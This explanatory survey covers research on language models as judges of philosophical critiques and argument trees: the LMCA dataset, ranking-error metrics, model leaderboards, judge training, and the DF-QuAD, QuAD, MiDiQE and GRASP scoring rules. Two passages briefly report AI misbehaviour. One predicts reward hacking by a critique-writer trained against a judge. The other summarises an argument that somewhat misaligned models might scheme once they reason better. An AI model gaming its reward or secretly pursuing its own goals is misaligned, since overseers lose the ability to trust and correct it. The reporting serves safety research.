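One critique's objection is that premise 1 already contains an "ought". Three experts rated this critique 0, 0 and 0.05 overall. The word appears in premise 1 only in a report of what Aunt Dahlia thinks, so someone who thinks that Bertie has no duties to anybody could still accept the premise.

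Another critique concerns premise 2. For the argument to work, that premise has to imply that if Aunt Dahlia believes we ought to do something, we ought to do it, which is a sweeping moral claim. The same experts rated this critique 0.95, 1 and 1. A philosopher might still dispute whether such a conditional claim counts as moral, but being right about that wouldn't strengthen the first critique.

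Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, rated the first critique 0.9. Its written reasoning described premise 1 as grammatically descriptive, but also as a premise that "smuggles in normative content through the belief's content", which it called a well-known fallacy. The model seems to have matched the critique to a familiar and often correct complaint about arguments of this type without checking whether the complaint was true of this premise. The fallacy detectors in an earlier section matched patterns in a similar way.

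The two critiques open with the same sentence, and all three experts gave each a 1 for centrality. They attack different premises, so a judge has to work through the argument to tell them apart. Cooper and colleagues regard the error as fairly typical, in that the model reached a wrong conclusion without much thought. Putting rated examples in the prompt made models reason more thoroughly and prevented some of these failures.

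### The weighted pairwise ranking error

The simplest way to score a judge is to average the differences between its ratings and the experts', but a model that understands little can do well on this measure by rating everything near the average, which was a bit over 0.3. When Cooper and colleagues tried one such measure, mean squared error, only a few frontier models beat a program that gave every critique the average score.

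Their main measure therefore looks at order. Take two critiques i and j of the same text, where the expert's overall ratings are r_i > r_j. The error is

- 0 if the model also rates i higher,
- r_i − r_j if the model rates j higher,
- (r_i − r_j)/2 if the model rates them equally.

The program averages these errors over all pairs for each text, then averages over the texts. Ranking a pair in the wrong order adds little to the error if the expert gave the two nearly equal scores, which makes sense because a gap of 0.02 could easily be noise.

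Suppose an expert rates three critiques of the column. "It never explains how shops would get deliveries" gets 0.5, "the next town also opened a railway station that month" gets 0.3, and "it ignores the rich complexity of urban life" gets 0. A model gives them 0.6, 0.6 and 0.7, in the same order.

| Pair | Expert's gap | Model's order | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliveries and railway | 0.2 | Tied | 0.1 |
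| Deliveries and complexity | 0.5 | Reversed | 0.5 |
| Railway and complexity | 0.3 | Reversed | 0.3 |

The average is 0.3. The worst possible score on these three is 0.33, and random guessing would average half that. An error of 0.08, for example, can't be interpreted without knowing what guessing would score on the same critiques.

The measure also does not penalise some serious mistakes. If Opus 4 had given the good critique of the Aunt Dahlia argument 0.95, its ranking error on that pair would be zero, despite the 0.9 it gave to a worthless one. A second measure, the custom weighted loss, penalises that high rating. Half of the loss is the difference in overall ratings, and the other half comes from the remaining ratings, with the most weight on the product of centrality and strength. Opus 4's judgement of the first critique has a loss of 0.73 out of a possible 1 when compared with the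 ratings of Emery Cooper, the project's main rater. The best model's average loss over the dataset was 0.21.

### Results from 2025

The ranking errors below come from 856 pairs of critiques, with Cooper's ratings as the reference. Random guessing gets half the pairs wrong, so getting every pair wrong would double its error, to about 0.35. The last column divides each error by this maximum.

| Model | Ranking error | Comparisons wrong, by weight |
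|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.080 | 23% |
| o3-pro | 0.083 | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.115 | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.127 | 37% |
| GPT-4o | 0.146 | 42% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.158 | 46% |
| Random guessing | 0.173 | 50% |

The 95% margins are about ±0.02, so the order of the top three could be due to chance, but the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 is much too large for that. GPT-4.1 was the strongest model in ArgBench, where it barely beat guessing on argument quality. A newer model might have done clearly better there too, though ArgBench's crowd labels are harder to predict than one careful rater's.

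The ranking of models followed general ability fairly closely, with newer and larger models usually ahead of older and smaller ones from the same company. Cooper and colleagues had half expected newer models to do worse, because training a model to please its users, or to stay within accepted opinion, could make it a poorer critic of arguments.

Reasoning modes, in which a model works through a problem at length before answering, made little difference. With the mode on, Claude Opus 4.1's error fell from 0.090 to 0.086, while Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 0.098 to 0.112. The researchers' best guess is that companies train these modes mainly on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer, and that the training doesn't carry over to philosophy. But the prompt told every model to think step by step, so models wrote out some reasoning even with the mode off. The comparison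 is therefore little evidence of whether reasoning helps at all, only of whether more of it does.

The dataset also provides little evidence about the effect of text length. It includes some complete blog posts, but the examples in the paper are a paragraph or less, and the researchers don't break down the scores by length.

### How closely the experts agree

Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques, and Caspar Oesterheld rated 211. On the 209 they both rated, Oesterheld's custom weighted loss against Cooper's first ratings was 0.139, compared with 0.208 for GPT-5 (lower means closer agreement). Two other raters, Alexander Kastner and Linh Chi Nguyen, had losses of 0.159 and 0.151. So by late 2025 the best model agreed with Cooper's ratings less than her colleagues did, but not by a wide margin.

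The team also ran a more thorough test on 52 critiques. Four people rated all of them and two more rated some, without seeing one another's ratings. They then discussed their differences for seven or eight hours, and were told to change a rating only for reasons to do with the argument, not because others disagreed. Before the discussion, the raters' average distance from the group's final verdict ranged from 0.081 to 0.127, while GPT-5's was 0.169. This comparison somewhat favors the humans, because each rater's own view helped form the verdict.

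Most of the large disagreements arose because raters read the position or the critique differently, and discussion resolved nearly all of them. In one case, the raters came to agree closely on the strength of a critique despite holding opposite views on whether its conclusion was true. This is the paper's best evidence for the idea behind the dataset, though it is only one case.

Three large disagreements remained. One concerned a text arguing that poverty doesn't reduce anyone's freedom, because only interference by other people can do that. According to the critique, it is odd to call someone unfree to walk if their government removed their legs at birth, but not if they were born without legs. The experts' overall ratings ranged from 0.35 to 0.78, and the critique depends on an intuition that not all of them shared. Another disagreement concerned a proposal to force residential districts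 to match the country's ethnic proportions. The critique appeals to people's right to choose where they live, and the raters disagreed about whether anyone proposing the policy would already have taken that into account. Their ratings ranged from 0.13 to 0.70.

The raters are a small group of colleagues who wrote the rubric, applied it together for months and discussed their disagreements. Philosophers with other training might agree with them less, and Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that other raters might have produced different results.

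Cooper also rechecked her ratings where they differed most from those of the strongest model judges. On the 52 test critiques, this kind of rechecking reduced her distance from the group's final verdict from 0.123 to 0.077. She thought the second look had helped far more than the models' judgements had. However, this method gives the models some influence over the labels used to test them.

### The 2026 version and the Conceptual Reasoning Index

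By August 2026 the dataset had grown to 1,461 arguments against 560 position texts. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, combine it with two smaller tests:

- **LMCA**, with 60% of the weight.
- **ACCoRD**, with 20%, which checks whether a model's answers are consistent. For example, a model should not think it more probable that A and B are both true than that A is true. The index uses 567 checks of this kind that the team approved by hand.
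- **DTBench**, with 20%, which has 407 multiple-choice questions on decision theory, about situations where somebody can predict the model's behaviour or where it deals with copies of itself.

Two-fifths of the index therefore measures something other than judging arguments.

Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the LMCA scores, describes the new score as the Pearson correlation between the model's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. A Pearson correlation is 1 when one set of ratings rises in a straight line with the other. Like a rank correlation, it ignores whether the ratings are too high overall. The earlier score was a ranking error, so higher is now better, and new scores can't be compared with the 0.080 from 2025.

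The new measure can use texts with only one critique, and the 2025 version had many such texts. But the measure also compares critiques of different texts, so a judge that merely detects which critiques came from a careful human writer could benefit more than it could when comparing critiques of the same text.

The experts' ratings are noisy, so the team expects that even an ideal judge would score only about 85 on LMCA. The other two tests have ceilings of about 100, which puts the index's ceiling at about 91 (0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100). On 10 August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest index score, 73.6, with a 95% margin of 2.1. Scores have risen roughly linearly since late 2024.

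Opus 5's index score of 73.6 means that it must have scored at least 56 on LMCA, even if it got full marks on the other two tests. DTBench scores are already close to the ceiling, with another model, Claude Fable 5, answering 98% of the questions correctly. If Opus 5 scored near 100 on DTBench and between 50 and 90 on ACCoRD, its LMCA score is between about 59 and 73. A score in that range is a strong correlation with the experts but well short of 85. The team loosely extrapolates that models will start to reach the LMCA ceiling around August 2027.

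The larger dataset still depends heavily on one rater, Cooper, who rated all but 16 of the arguments. The 2,140 ratings are too few for most arguments to have two. At least 782 must have only one, so their "average of the experts" is a single expert's opinion.

Anthropic's model came first on the index, and the team behind the index works with Anthropic. Of the six people who announced it, two are at Anthropic and four are at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. There is no sign that this connection has biased the scores. When largely the same team ranked models in 2025, two OpenAI models scored higher than Anthropic's best. But outsiders can't easily check for bias, because the data are private and researchers have to request access. Keeping the data private makes it harder for a company to train on the test, deliberately or by accident. It also means that Epoch AI's figures are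 taken from the index's own leaderboard rather than measured independently.

### Training a judge on the experts' ratings

If models fall short of the experts because nobody has shown them what a good critique looks like, a few hundred rated examples might help a lot. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* (2026) describes a test of this idea on Qwen 3.6-27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters.

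The researchers asked the model for a single digit from 0 to 9, with no reasoning. Before a model produces a digit, it assigns a probability to each one, and the rating is the average of the digits weighted by those probabilities. For example, a model evenly split between 7 and 8 gives a rating of 7.5. This method takes one pass through the model and gives the same answer every time. The usual method is to have the model write out its reasoning several times and average the resulting ratings. That is slow, and it is hard to train because the experts left ratings but seldom wrote down their reasons.

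Training then moves the model's probabilities towards a bell curve centred on the expert's rating. If the target were only the average, the model could match a rating in the middle of the scale by putting half its probability at each end.

Before training, Qwen's ranking error was only slightly higher in a single pass without reasoning (0.108) than with reasoning (0.100). Claude Opus 4.8's error rose more, from 0.050 with reasoning to about 0.065 without. This small test suggests that a strong model does better on this task with reasoning than without it.

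The researchers split the data into training and test sets in five ways, and the trained model beat the original on the test critiques every time. On average it closed about half the gap to Opus 4.8, and it often matched Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also found that they had stopped training too early. On one of the five splits, the error fell from 0.111 to 0.076 after the normal training and to 0.053 after four times as many passes over the data. If that holds for the other four, the remaining gap to Opus 4.8 may be mostly due to insufficient training time.

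Most of the gain came from weak critiques. The table shows Qwen's ratings for critiques that the expert rated 0.1 or lower in one test set.

| Writer of the weak critique | Number | Average rating before training | Rated 0.9 or more before | Rated 0.9 or more after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| Human | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

The untrained model scored both groups too high, and was much more likely to give top marks to a worthless critique if a model had written it. The researchers suggest that it may have treated fluency or confidence as a sign of quality.

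The 29% does not estimate how often a model would overrate an ordinary weak critique. When the team added model-written critiques to LMCA, it had model judges rate a large number of them and favoured those that the best judges disagreed on or rated highly, rightly or wrongly. The weak ones in the dataset are therefore there partly because a judge had overrated them. The selection was fairly loose, though, and did not target Qwen in particular.

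Most critiques in LMCA get low ratings, so a model could achieve the drop to 0% just by learning to rate everything lower, which would keep it from giving 0.9 to a bad critique. That can't be the whole explanation, because the ranking error also fell, and it doesn't depend on the general level of the ratings.

Another possibility is that the model learned to recognise who wrote a critique. In the 2025 data, the model-written critiques were disproportionately weak, and the long ones the team wrote were almost always strong. Cooper and colleagues warned that a judge could probably score well by picking up on such differences without following the argument. To test this, the judge-training team had the critiques reworded. The trained model gave them nearly the same ratings as before and kept its advantage over the original model. Results on critiques translated into Mandarin were mixed, and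 the trained model did worse than the original on two of the five divisions. Longer training may help. It reduced the error on the translations from 0.084 to 0.055, but the team tried it on only one division, where the trained model was already ahead of the original.

So the judge had not simply memorised the experts' wording. It could still be relying on features that rewording doesn't change, such as how many points a critique makes or how specific they are. A harder test would use pairs like the two critiques of the Aunt Dahlia argument, which share their structure and most of their vocabulary but differ in whether they are right.

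### What researchers want the judge for

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* aims to use such judges as reward models. One model would write critiques, the judge would rate them, and training would make highly rated critiques more likely. The paper predicts that reward hacking will be a major problem, with the writer learning to exploit the judge's weaknesses instead of reasoning better. If the judge still overrates one critique in a thousand, a writer trained against it could easily learn what such critiques have in common and produce little else. The 0% in the table doesn't rule this out, because nobody had optimised those critiques against the trained judge.

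Careful human ratings would still be needed to catch this, but LMCA may allow more use of each rating. In 2026, Cooper and colleagues had one model write a new critique of a text. A second model then rated it after seeing the rubric and the experts' ratings of existing critiques of the same text. They report that this gives fairly accurate ratings, though they have not yet added models' skill at writing critiques to the index.

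The wider aim is to make AI useful for research on the risks of AI. Models learn best from plentiful data and reliable feedback, and much of this research offers neither. Cooper gives two reasons in a post on the forum LessWrong. Some of the work concerns AI systems more capable than any human, which have no obvious precedent. And some decisions may have to be right the first time, which rules out trial and error. In both cases people have to rely on arguments, so it would help to have a model that could tell a sound objection from one that only looks sound. The researchers hope that if models acquire this skill before dangerous ones, more of the work will be done in time.

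williawa (2026) argues in *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning* that improving the skill is itself dangerous. On this view, current models are already somewhat misaligned, meaning their aims differ from what their developers intended. Their weakness at philosophical reasoning does much to keep them from scheming, or secretly pursuing those aims. A model that reasoned better might work out a consistent set of goals of its own and how to pursue them.

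The post that williawa is answering acknowledges the danger and treats it as a more serious drawback than speeding up AI in general, but expects the benefit to safety research to outweigh it. The two sides disagree about what a model would do with the skill. Testing this would require observing how models behave as their LMCA scores rise, because a model could rate every critique as the experts do whatever its aims were.

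## Computing a verdict from an argument tree

The Qwen judge trained on LMCA answers with a single digit. If it gives a critique a 3 and the critique's author thinks it deserves a 9, the author has no reasoning to dispute. Researchers in computational argumentation instead split the task between a language model and a fixed rule. The model draws the argument tree and gives each node a starting score between 0 and 1. The rule then computes the strength of the main claim from these scores and the supports and attacks in the tree.

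Logicians call such a rule a gradual semantics, and there are several. According to *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics* (2026), these rules typically have two steps. The first combines the strengths of a node's supporters and attackers, and the second uses the result to raise or lower the node's starting score.

### Two rules for the same tree

The calculation below leaves out S6 and S7. S2 and S3 support S1, S4 attacks S1, and S5 attacks S4. Every sentence starts at 0.5, which is neutral.

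Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2025), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, use a rule from 2016 called DF-QuAD. It combines the strengths v₁, v₂, … of several nodes as

F = 1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂)…,

with F = 0 if there are none. Let s be the result for a node's supporters and a the result for its attackers. A node with starting score v then ends at

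- v + (1 − v)(s − a) if s is at least as large as a,
- v − v(a − s) if a is larger.

The calculation begins at the ends of the tree. Nothing supports or attacks S2, S3 or S5, so they stay at 0.5. S4 has one attacker and falls to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The supporters of S1 combine to 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, and its only attacker, S4, has 0.25. S1 therefore ends at 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 0.75.

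QuAD is an older rule, which *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* uses. It computes one figure from the attackers and another from the supporters:

- attacked: v(1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)…
- supported: 1 − (1 − v)(1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…

A node with only attackers gets the first figure, a node with only supporters gets the second, and a node with both gets the average of the two. S4 again falls to 0.25. For S1, the first figure is 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375 and the second is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.875, so S1 ends at 0.625.

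The two rules therefore give different results for the same tree and starting scores, which can change the verdict. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) describes a later system that accepts a claim scoring two-thirds or above, rejects one scoring one-third or below, and otherwise answers "uncertain". With those limits, the verdict on the closure would be "accept" under DF-QuAD and "uncertain" under QuAD.

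One reason to prefer DF-QuAD (the "DF" stands for "discontinuity-free") is that an objection with no strength doesn't lower the score of the claim it attacks. If the shopkeepers' objection, S4, had a strength of 0, QuAD would give S1 a strength of 0.6875 with S4 in the tree and 0.875 without it. DF-QuAD would give 0.875 in both cases.

Under both rules, the columnist gains from the straw man, S5, until someone detects it. While S5 stays in the tree, it halves the strength of the shopkeepers' objection, S4. Removing it returns S4 to 0.5 and lowers S1 to 0.625 under DF-QuAD and 0.5625 under QuAD. Neither rule can help detect the straw man, because the only inputs are the scores and lines in the tree.

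### One wrong link

The table shows S1's final strength after various changes to the tree.

| Tree | DF-QuAD | QuAD |
|---|---|---|
| As drawn | 0.750 | 0.625 |
| S5 struck out as a straw man | 0.625 | 0.563 |
| S4 mislabelled as a support for S1 | 0.906 | 0.906 |
| S5 attached to S1 instead of S4, as an attack | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| S7 kept as a third support for S1 | 0.813 | 0.656 |

Mislabelling S4 changes the result more than the straw man does. Attaching S5 to the wrong node returns S1 to its starting score, and because the 2025 system accepts only claims scoring above 0.5, the verdict changes from "accept" to "reject". Errors like these would be common in practice, since the trained systems described earlier found links in student essays with an F1 of little more than 0.6.

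The last row counts a restated claim as a new reason. S7 only repeats S1, so it should add nothing. The formula for F also gives the probability that at least one of several *independent* events happens, but restatements of one reason aren't independent. Merging paraphrases before the calculation removes most of this problem, but it doesn't help with linked premises, which both rules count separately. If an analyst added "the two towns are alike" as another support for S1 and scored it 0, S3 would still count in full, although it can't support S1 without that premise.

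Starting scores can matter even more than links. An analyst might rate S3 as thin evidence (0.2), S4 as a serious objection (0.9), and S5 as a straw man (0). S1's final score is then 0.35 under DF-QuAD and 0.425 under QuAD, so the closure loses under both.

Giving every node a score of 0.5 avoids having to choose individual scores, but it can produce odd results. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* does this and lists it as a limitation. In one of its debates, on whether random breath tests deter drunk driving, an argument in favour cites a US Centers for Disease Control report of 20% fewer alcohol-related crashes in states with checkpoints. The reply, that hard-core drinkers don't respond to legal incentives, may be true but doesn't dispute the crash figures. QuAD still halves the argument's strength from 0.5 to 0.25, as it would for any unanswered attack that starts at 0.5.

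### Letting a model argue with itself

The 2025 system, which Freedman and colleagues call an argumentative language model, checks single factual claims. The model writes one argument for the claim and one against it. In a deeper version, it also writes one argument for and one against each of those, which makes seven nodes including the claim. The model then scores each argument, and DF-QuAD computes the claim's strength. The claim starts at either 0.5 or the model's confidence that it is true.

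They tested seven models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 8B, on three sets of 500 claims, which covered common misconceptions, multi-step reasoning questions and medical exam problems. Half of the claims in each set were true. The table shows accuracy averaged over all models and sets.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Asking whether the claim is true | 66% |
| Asking for a confidence from 0 to 100 | 66% |
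| Step-by-step reasoning | 68% |
| Three nodes, claim starts at 0.5 | 60% |
| Seven nodes, claim starts at 0.5 | 62% |
| Three nodes, claim starts at the model's confidence | 66% |
| Seven nodes, claim starts at the model's confidence | 65% |

Freedman and colleagues conclude that their method performs comparably with step-by-step reasoning. This is roughly true of the trees in the last two rows, but they do no better than the model's confidence alone. When the verdict depends only on the arguments, accuracy falls by four to six points. So most of the method's accuracy probably comes from the model's direct assessment of the claim, which the tree was meant to replace. The pattern is the same for GPT-4o, a larger model tested only on the medical claims. It was 85% accurate when asked directly, 74% with three nodes and a neutral start, and 83% when the claim started at the model's own confidence.

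The tree gives users a way to contest the verdict. In one example, the system wrongly rejected a true claim because of an attacking argument it had scored at 0.9. A user who spotted a fallacy in that argument lowered its score to 0.5, and the verdict changed to "true". With an ordinary chatbot, the user could only object and hope for a better answer. Freedman and colleagues also prove that under DF-QuAD, raising an argument's score never weakens the claim if the argument is on the claim's side, and never strengthens it if the argument is on the other side.

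The proof doesn't guarantee that a correction will have any effect. If one supporter already has a strength of 1, the supporters' combined strength is 1 whatever the others score. The rule also applies corrections whether or not the user is right, so a columnist could raise S5 to 1 or a shopkeeper could lower it to 0.

### Training the scores

The 2026 system trains the scorer that sets the starting scores. The DF-QuAD formula is smooth enough that a training program can trace an error in the verdict back to the node scores that caused it and adjust the scorer. Freedman and colleagues trained the scorer this way on arguments about claims labelled true, false or uncertain. Each claim starts at 0.5, and the language model can write any number of arguments for and against it, but no replies to those arguments.

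All the methods in the table use Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model. The first test has 750 claims, divided equally among three kinds. The second has 1,746 real-world claims, and its scores are averages of the accuracy on each kind, so guessing would score 33% on both tests.

| Method | Balanced claims | Real-world claims |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, no training | 64% | 45% |
| Direct answer, trained on labelled examples | 66% | 45% |
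| Direct answer, trained by reinforcement learning | 59% | 49% |
| Tree, every score 0.5 | 56% | 41% |
| Tree, scores from prompting the model | 59% | 41% |
| Tree, trained scorer | 68% | 46% |

Without training, the trees again do worse than direct answers. With a trained scorer, they do about as well. They beat the best direct method by only about 14 of the 750 balanced claims, and they do worse than the best one on the real-world claims. Training the model to write better arguments helps much less than training the scorer, and doing both is no better than training the scorer alone.

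Freedman and colleagues also had GPT-5 write sets of four arguments in descending order of quality and checked whether each scorer put them in that order. The untrained model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the intended order, compared with 0.71 for the scorer in the table. Adding the order of the arguments to the training raised the correlation to 0.92 but cut accuracy on the balanced claims from 68% to 58%. The scores that best predicted verdicts were therefore not the best measure of argument quality. Someone who wants to contest a verdict can trace it to a node, but the score there may not reflect how good the argument is.

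The two studies also leave out much of what makes a column hard to assess. The models wrote the arguments themselves, so they didn't have to find any in a text, and the claims had reference answers. The only debates in the second test were lists of points for and against, in which no point attacked another as S5 attacks S4. Someone who applied DF-QuAD to a longer text would have to find the arguments and work out which ones respond to others. *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (2026) uses the rule on parliamentary debates, where speakers do reply to one another.

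### Does an essay answer its own objections?

*Assessing the Minimal Dialectical Quality in Argumentation* (Rocha, Cozman and Villata, 2026) starts from a finished essay. It presents MiDiQE, a system that estimates the probability that the essay has *minimal dialectical quality*, meaning it supports its main claims with adequate reasons and effectively rebuts any counterarguments it mentions. An essay can meet this standard whatever its style and even if its facts are wrong. The column is the kind of text the standard is meant for, since the columnist raises an objection in S4 and has to answer it.

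MiDiQE first uses small trained models to extract the argument tree. Other small trained models score how well the supports for each claim back it and how forceful the attacks on it are. A logic program then computes the probability that each main claim survives, which requires its supports to hold and the attacks on it to fail.

This rule is stricter than QuAD in two ways. First, it requires every supporter of a claim to survive, so it treats all supports as linked. If an unanswered objection defeated S3, S1 would fall too, even though S2 was untouched. Second, it requires every main claim to survive. In one worked example, an essay has two main claims with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 of being acceptable, and the system is 80% and 90% sure that they are main claims. Multiplying the four figures gives 0.52, barely above the 0.5 needed to pass. If an essay states its conclusion twice, as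 the column does, both statements may therefore have to survive.

Rocha and colleagues compared MiDiQE with models that read the essay and judged it directly. The table gives macro-F1, as a percentage, for sorting essays into good and bad.

| Judge | Student essays | ChatGPT essays |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, asked directly | 35 | 62 |
| DeepSeek-R1, asked directly | 50 | 72 |
| Best small model trained on the labels | 50 | 69 |
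| MiDiQE, scoring supports and attacks | 71 | 65 |
| MiDiQE, scoring attacks only | 70 | 81 |

The student essays come from the persuasive-essay corpus. Rocha and colleagues computed the essays' labels from annotators' scores for the support, the counterarguments and the rebuttals, so the labels aren't overall human verdicts. The formula they used is built on the same idea of quality as MiDiQE, and they acknowledge the risk of circularity. The prompt for GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 explained minimal dialectical quality and gave examples, but a model could still read an essay well and produce a different label from the formula's.

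The ChatGPT essays are a better test of agreement with people, because two annotators marked them for contradictions, repetition and irrelevant content. MiDiQE's 81 on these essays is well above the results for direct judging, but the researchers chose between its two versions by their results on the same essays. The version that had done slightly better on the student essays scored only 65 here, below DeepSeek-R1. MiDiQE's numerical scores were also further from the human ones, typically off by about 37 points out of 100, compared with 20 for the best small trained model. It is unclear whether MiDiQE would beat a direct judge on new essays, and the comparison includes no language model newer than DeepSeek-R1.

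The student essays clearly show how much extraction errors reduce agreement with the reference scores. With human-drawn trees and human quality scores, the version that scores both supports and attacks reached a weighted kappa of 0.67. Kappa fell to 0.56 when the system's own quality scores replaced the human ones, and to 0.32 when its own trees were used as well.

One essay argues that governments should decide punishments case by case. Its writer concedes that fixed punishments would save judges' time and narrow the gap between rich and poor, but never answers either point, so the reference label is "bad". MiDiQE mislabelled both points as supports and passed the essay. This is the same mistake as reading S4 as a reason for the closure. It is easy to find in the diagram, which lists two arguments for fixed punishments as support for the opposite view.

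In another case, every stage worked correctly but the verdict differed from the reference. An essay in favor of censoring violence in the media includes an admission that the news has to report real violence. That admission defeats one of the supporting claims, and the essay fails because the rule requires all of them. The annotators had considered the flaw minor. QuAD or DF-QuAD would have lowered the main claim's score without necessarily rejecting it.

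### Arguments that attack each other

QuAD and DF-QuAD can't handle cycles. If the columnist says that the closure will help trade and the shopkeepers say that it will ruin trade, each claim attacks the other, so neither method can compute one claim's strength without already having the other's. MiDiQE's logic program allows cycles and can return a range of probabilities when either side might win.

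GRASP, a method for ranking all the arguments in a debate, deals with cycles by repetition. Misra, Orvieto and colleagues (2026), in *GRASP*, give every argument a strength of 1 and then update each one with

strength = (1 + 0.6 × defence) / (1 + attack).

"Attack" is the sum of the attackers' strengths, each multiplied by a weight from 0 to 1 for the force of its attack. "Defence" is a similar sum over the arguments that attack those attackers. Each new strength combines 90% of the newly calculated value with 10% of the old strength, which damps any swings, and the program repeats the update until the strengths settle. Misra and colleagues prove that the strengths always settle if the effects of attack and defence are small enough. Their experiments used settings well outside the range the proof covers, but the strengths still settled.

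GRASP's standard version uses only attacks, so S2 and S3 would not strengthen S1. With both attacks in the column at full weight, S5 keeps a strength of 1, S4 falls to 0.5 and S1 ends at 1.07. That puts S1 above S2 and S3, which are unattacked and stay at 1. Without S5, S1 would be at 0.5, so the straw man helps S1 even more than it does under QuAD. A judge who noticed that S5 distorts the objection could reduce this benefit by giving its attack a weight of only 0.2, which would leave S1 at 0.61.

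To test the method, Misra and colleagues had five language models write 7,000 arguments for 300 debates. Six other models, including GPT-5.2 Chat and Claude Haiku 4.5, then served as judges. Each judge ranked all the arguments in a debate directly and also scored how strongly each argument attacked each of the others. GRASP computed a second ranking from those scores. Agreement between two judges, measured by Kendall's tau, averaged 0.31 to 0.34 for the direct rankings and about 0.62 for GRASP's. In a debate about police searches, five judges placed one argument anywhere from 5th to 20th when ranking directly. With GRASP, it came first for five of the six judges and second for the other.

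Agreement doesn't show that the scores are accurate, though. Misra and colleagues found no correlation between GRASP's scores and human ratings of how convincing arguments are. They argue that GRASP instead measures how well an argument withstands the attacks actually made on it. That is worth measuring, but they acknowledge that they have little human evidence that GRASP does so.

There is some reason to doubt the attack scores themselves. In a debate about breaking up technology monopolies, some judges found at least a slight attack in 95% to 98% of the pairs, and others in 50% to 65%. Each debate of this type has 20 arguments, 10 on each side. If arguments attacked only the other side, at most about 53% of the pairs would contain attacks, so the first group of judges must have counted many arguments as attacks on their own side. Checking every score by hand would also be a lot of work,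 since 20 arguments make 380 ordered pairs.

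## How performance changes with length

Models often score lower on essays and debates than on arguments of a sentence or two. Pirozelli and colleagues' program, for instance, found argument components with an F1 of 0.60 in medical abstracts but only 0.33 in student essays, which are longer. But the essays also had different writers and annotation guidelines, and either difference alone could explain the gap.

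### What a fair test would need

A fair test would change only the length of the text and keep the task, the model and the marking standard the same. For example, a researcher could ask a model whether S6 of the column ("No one has given a reason against the closure") is true, then insert 2,000 words of neutral town history between S4 and S6 and ask again. The right answer is still no, because the added text is irrelevant to the question. If the model gets it wrong more often with the longer text, the added length is the cause.

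The position of the filler also matters. If it comes before S1, the text is just as long but S4 and S6 stay close together, so comparing the two versions would separate the effect of a long text from the effect of a long gap between those statements. Replacing the town history with more arguments about the closure would test something else, because the model would have more to analyse as well as more to read.

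### Why long texts might be harder

The number of possible links grows much faster than the number of real ones. Eleven components make 110 ordered pairs, but a tree that joins them all has only 10 links. With 39 components, there are 1,482 pairs and only 38 links. Suppose a program finds 90% of the real links and wrongly links 5% of the other pairs. With 11 components, it draws 9 correct links and 5 wrong ones, which gives an F1 of 0.75. With 39, it draws about 34 correct links and 72 wrong ones, and its F1 falls to 0.47, even though its error rates are the same.

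A program is also less likely to get a whole diagram right as the number of links grows. If it gets each link right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get every link right in about 35% of ten-link diagrams but only 1.5% of forty-link diagrams. How much this matters depends on what the diagram is used for. On average, 90% of the links are still right in both, and under a scoring rule such as QuAD, a mistake in a distant branch may barely change the main claim's score. But mislabelling an objection directly attached to the main claim can change the verdict in a text of any length.

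Some faults can be found only by comparing distant passages, as with S4 and S6. A model may also use some parts of a text better than others, so it could miss a fault because of where the fault appears.

Human labels may also become less reliable as texts get longer. Annotators who read an hour-long transcript can forget an objection from the first ten minutes and so miss a fault in the argument. A model that catches the fault is then marked wrong.

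### Controlled comparisons

*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) comes closest to a fair test, though its tasks don't involve assessing arguments. Two small models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, attempted the same problems with up to 30,000 extra tokens (words or parts of words) in the prompt. In some versions the filler was only blank space, placed either between the evidence and the question or before both. The models did worse on the padded problems even when they could retrieve the evidence perfectly.

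This is good evidence that length alone can hurt a small model. But the shortest filler was 7,500 tokens, or roughly 5,000 words, and most essays in this field are a few hundred words long, so the effect is more relevant to a full debate than to an essay. Larger and newer models may also be less affected.

A second controlled comparison measures how errors in dividing a text add to errors in labelling it. *Leveraging Small LLMs for Argument Mining in Education*, by Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, tested models on dividing school essays into segments and labelling each segment as one of seven types, such as claim, counterclaim or evidence. The test set had 419 essays with about nine segments each. The best F1 for the types among small open models was 80% when they were given the correct segments and 51% when they had to use their own. GPT-4o mini, a commercial model, did better in both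 conditions but still lost about 20 points.

The best small open model scored well on segmentation itself, with a word-level F1 of 88%. But a predicted segment counted only if it and a correct segment each covered more than half of the other, so a model that merged two short claims would usually lose at least one of them. The test shows how much errors in an early step can lower performance on a later one, but not whether this effect grows with length, because the researchers did not compare short essays with long ones.

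### A jury play in three acts

In *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, Reza Sanayei and colleagues tested four models released in 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet, Command R+ and Llama 3 70B) on debates of different sizes. Their longest texts came from *Twelve Angry Men*, a play about a jury's deliberations, whose three acts contain 39, 33 and 11 arguments. They also used 19 debates from Debatepedia, a collection of arguments for and against various proposals. These debates contain 13 arguments on average.

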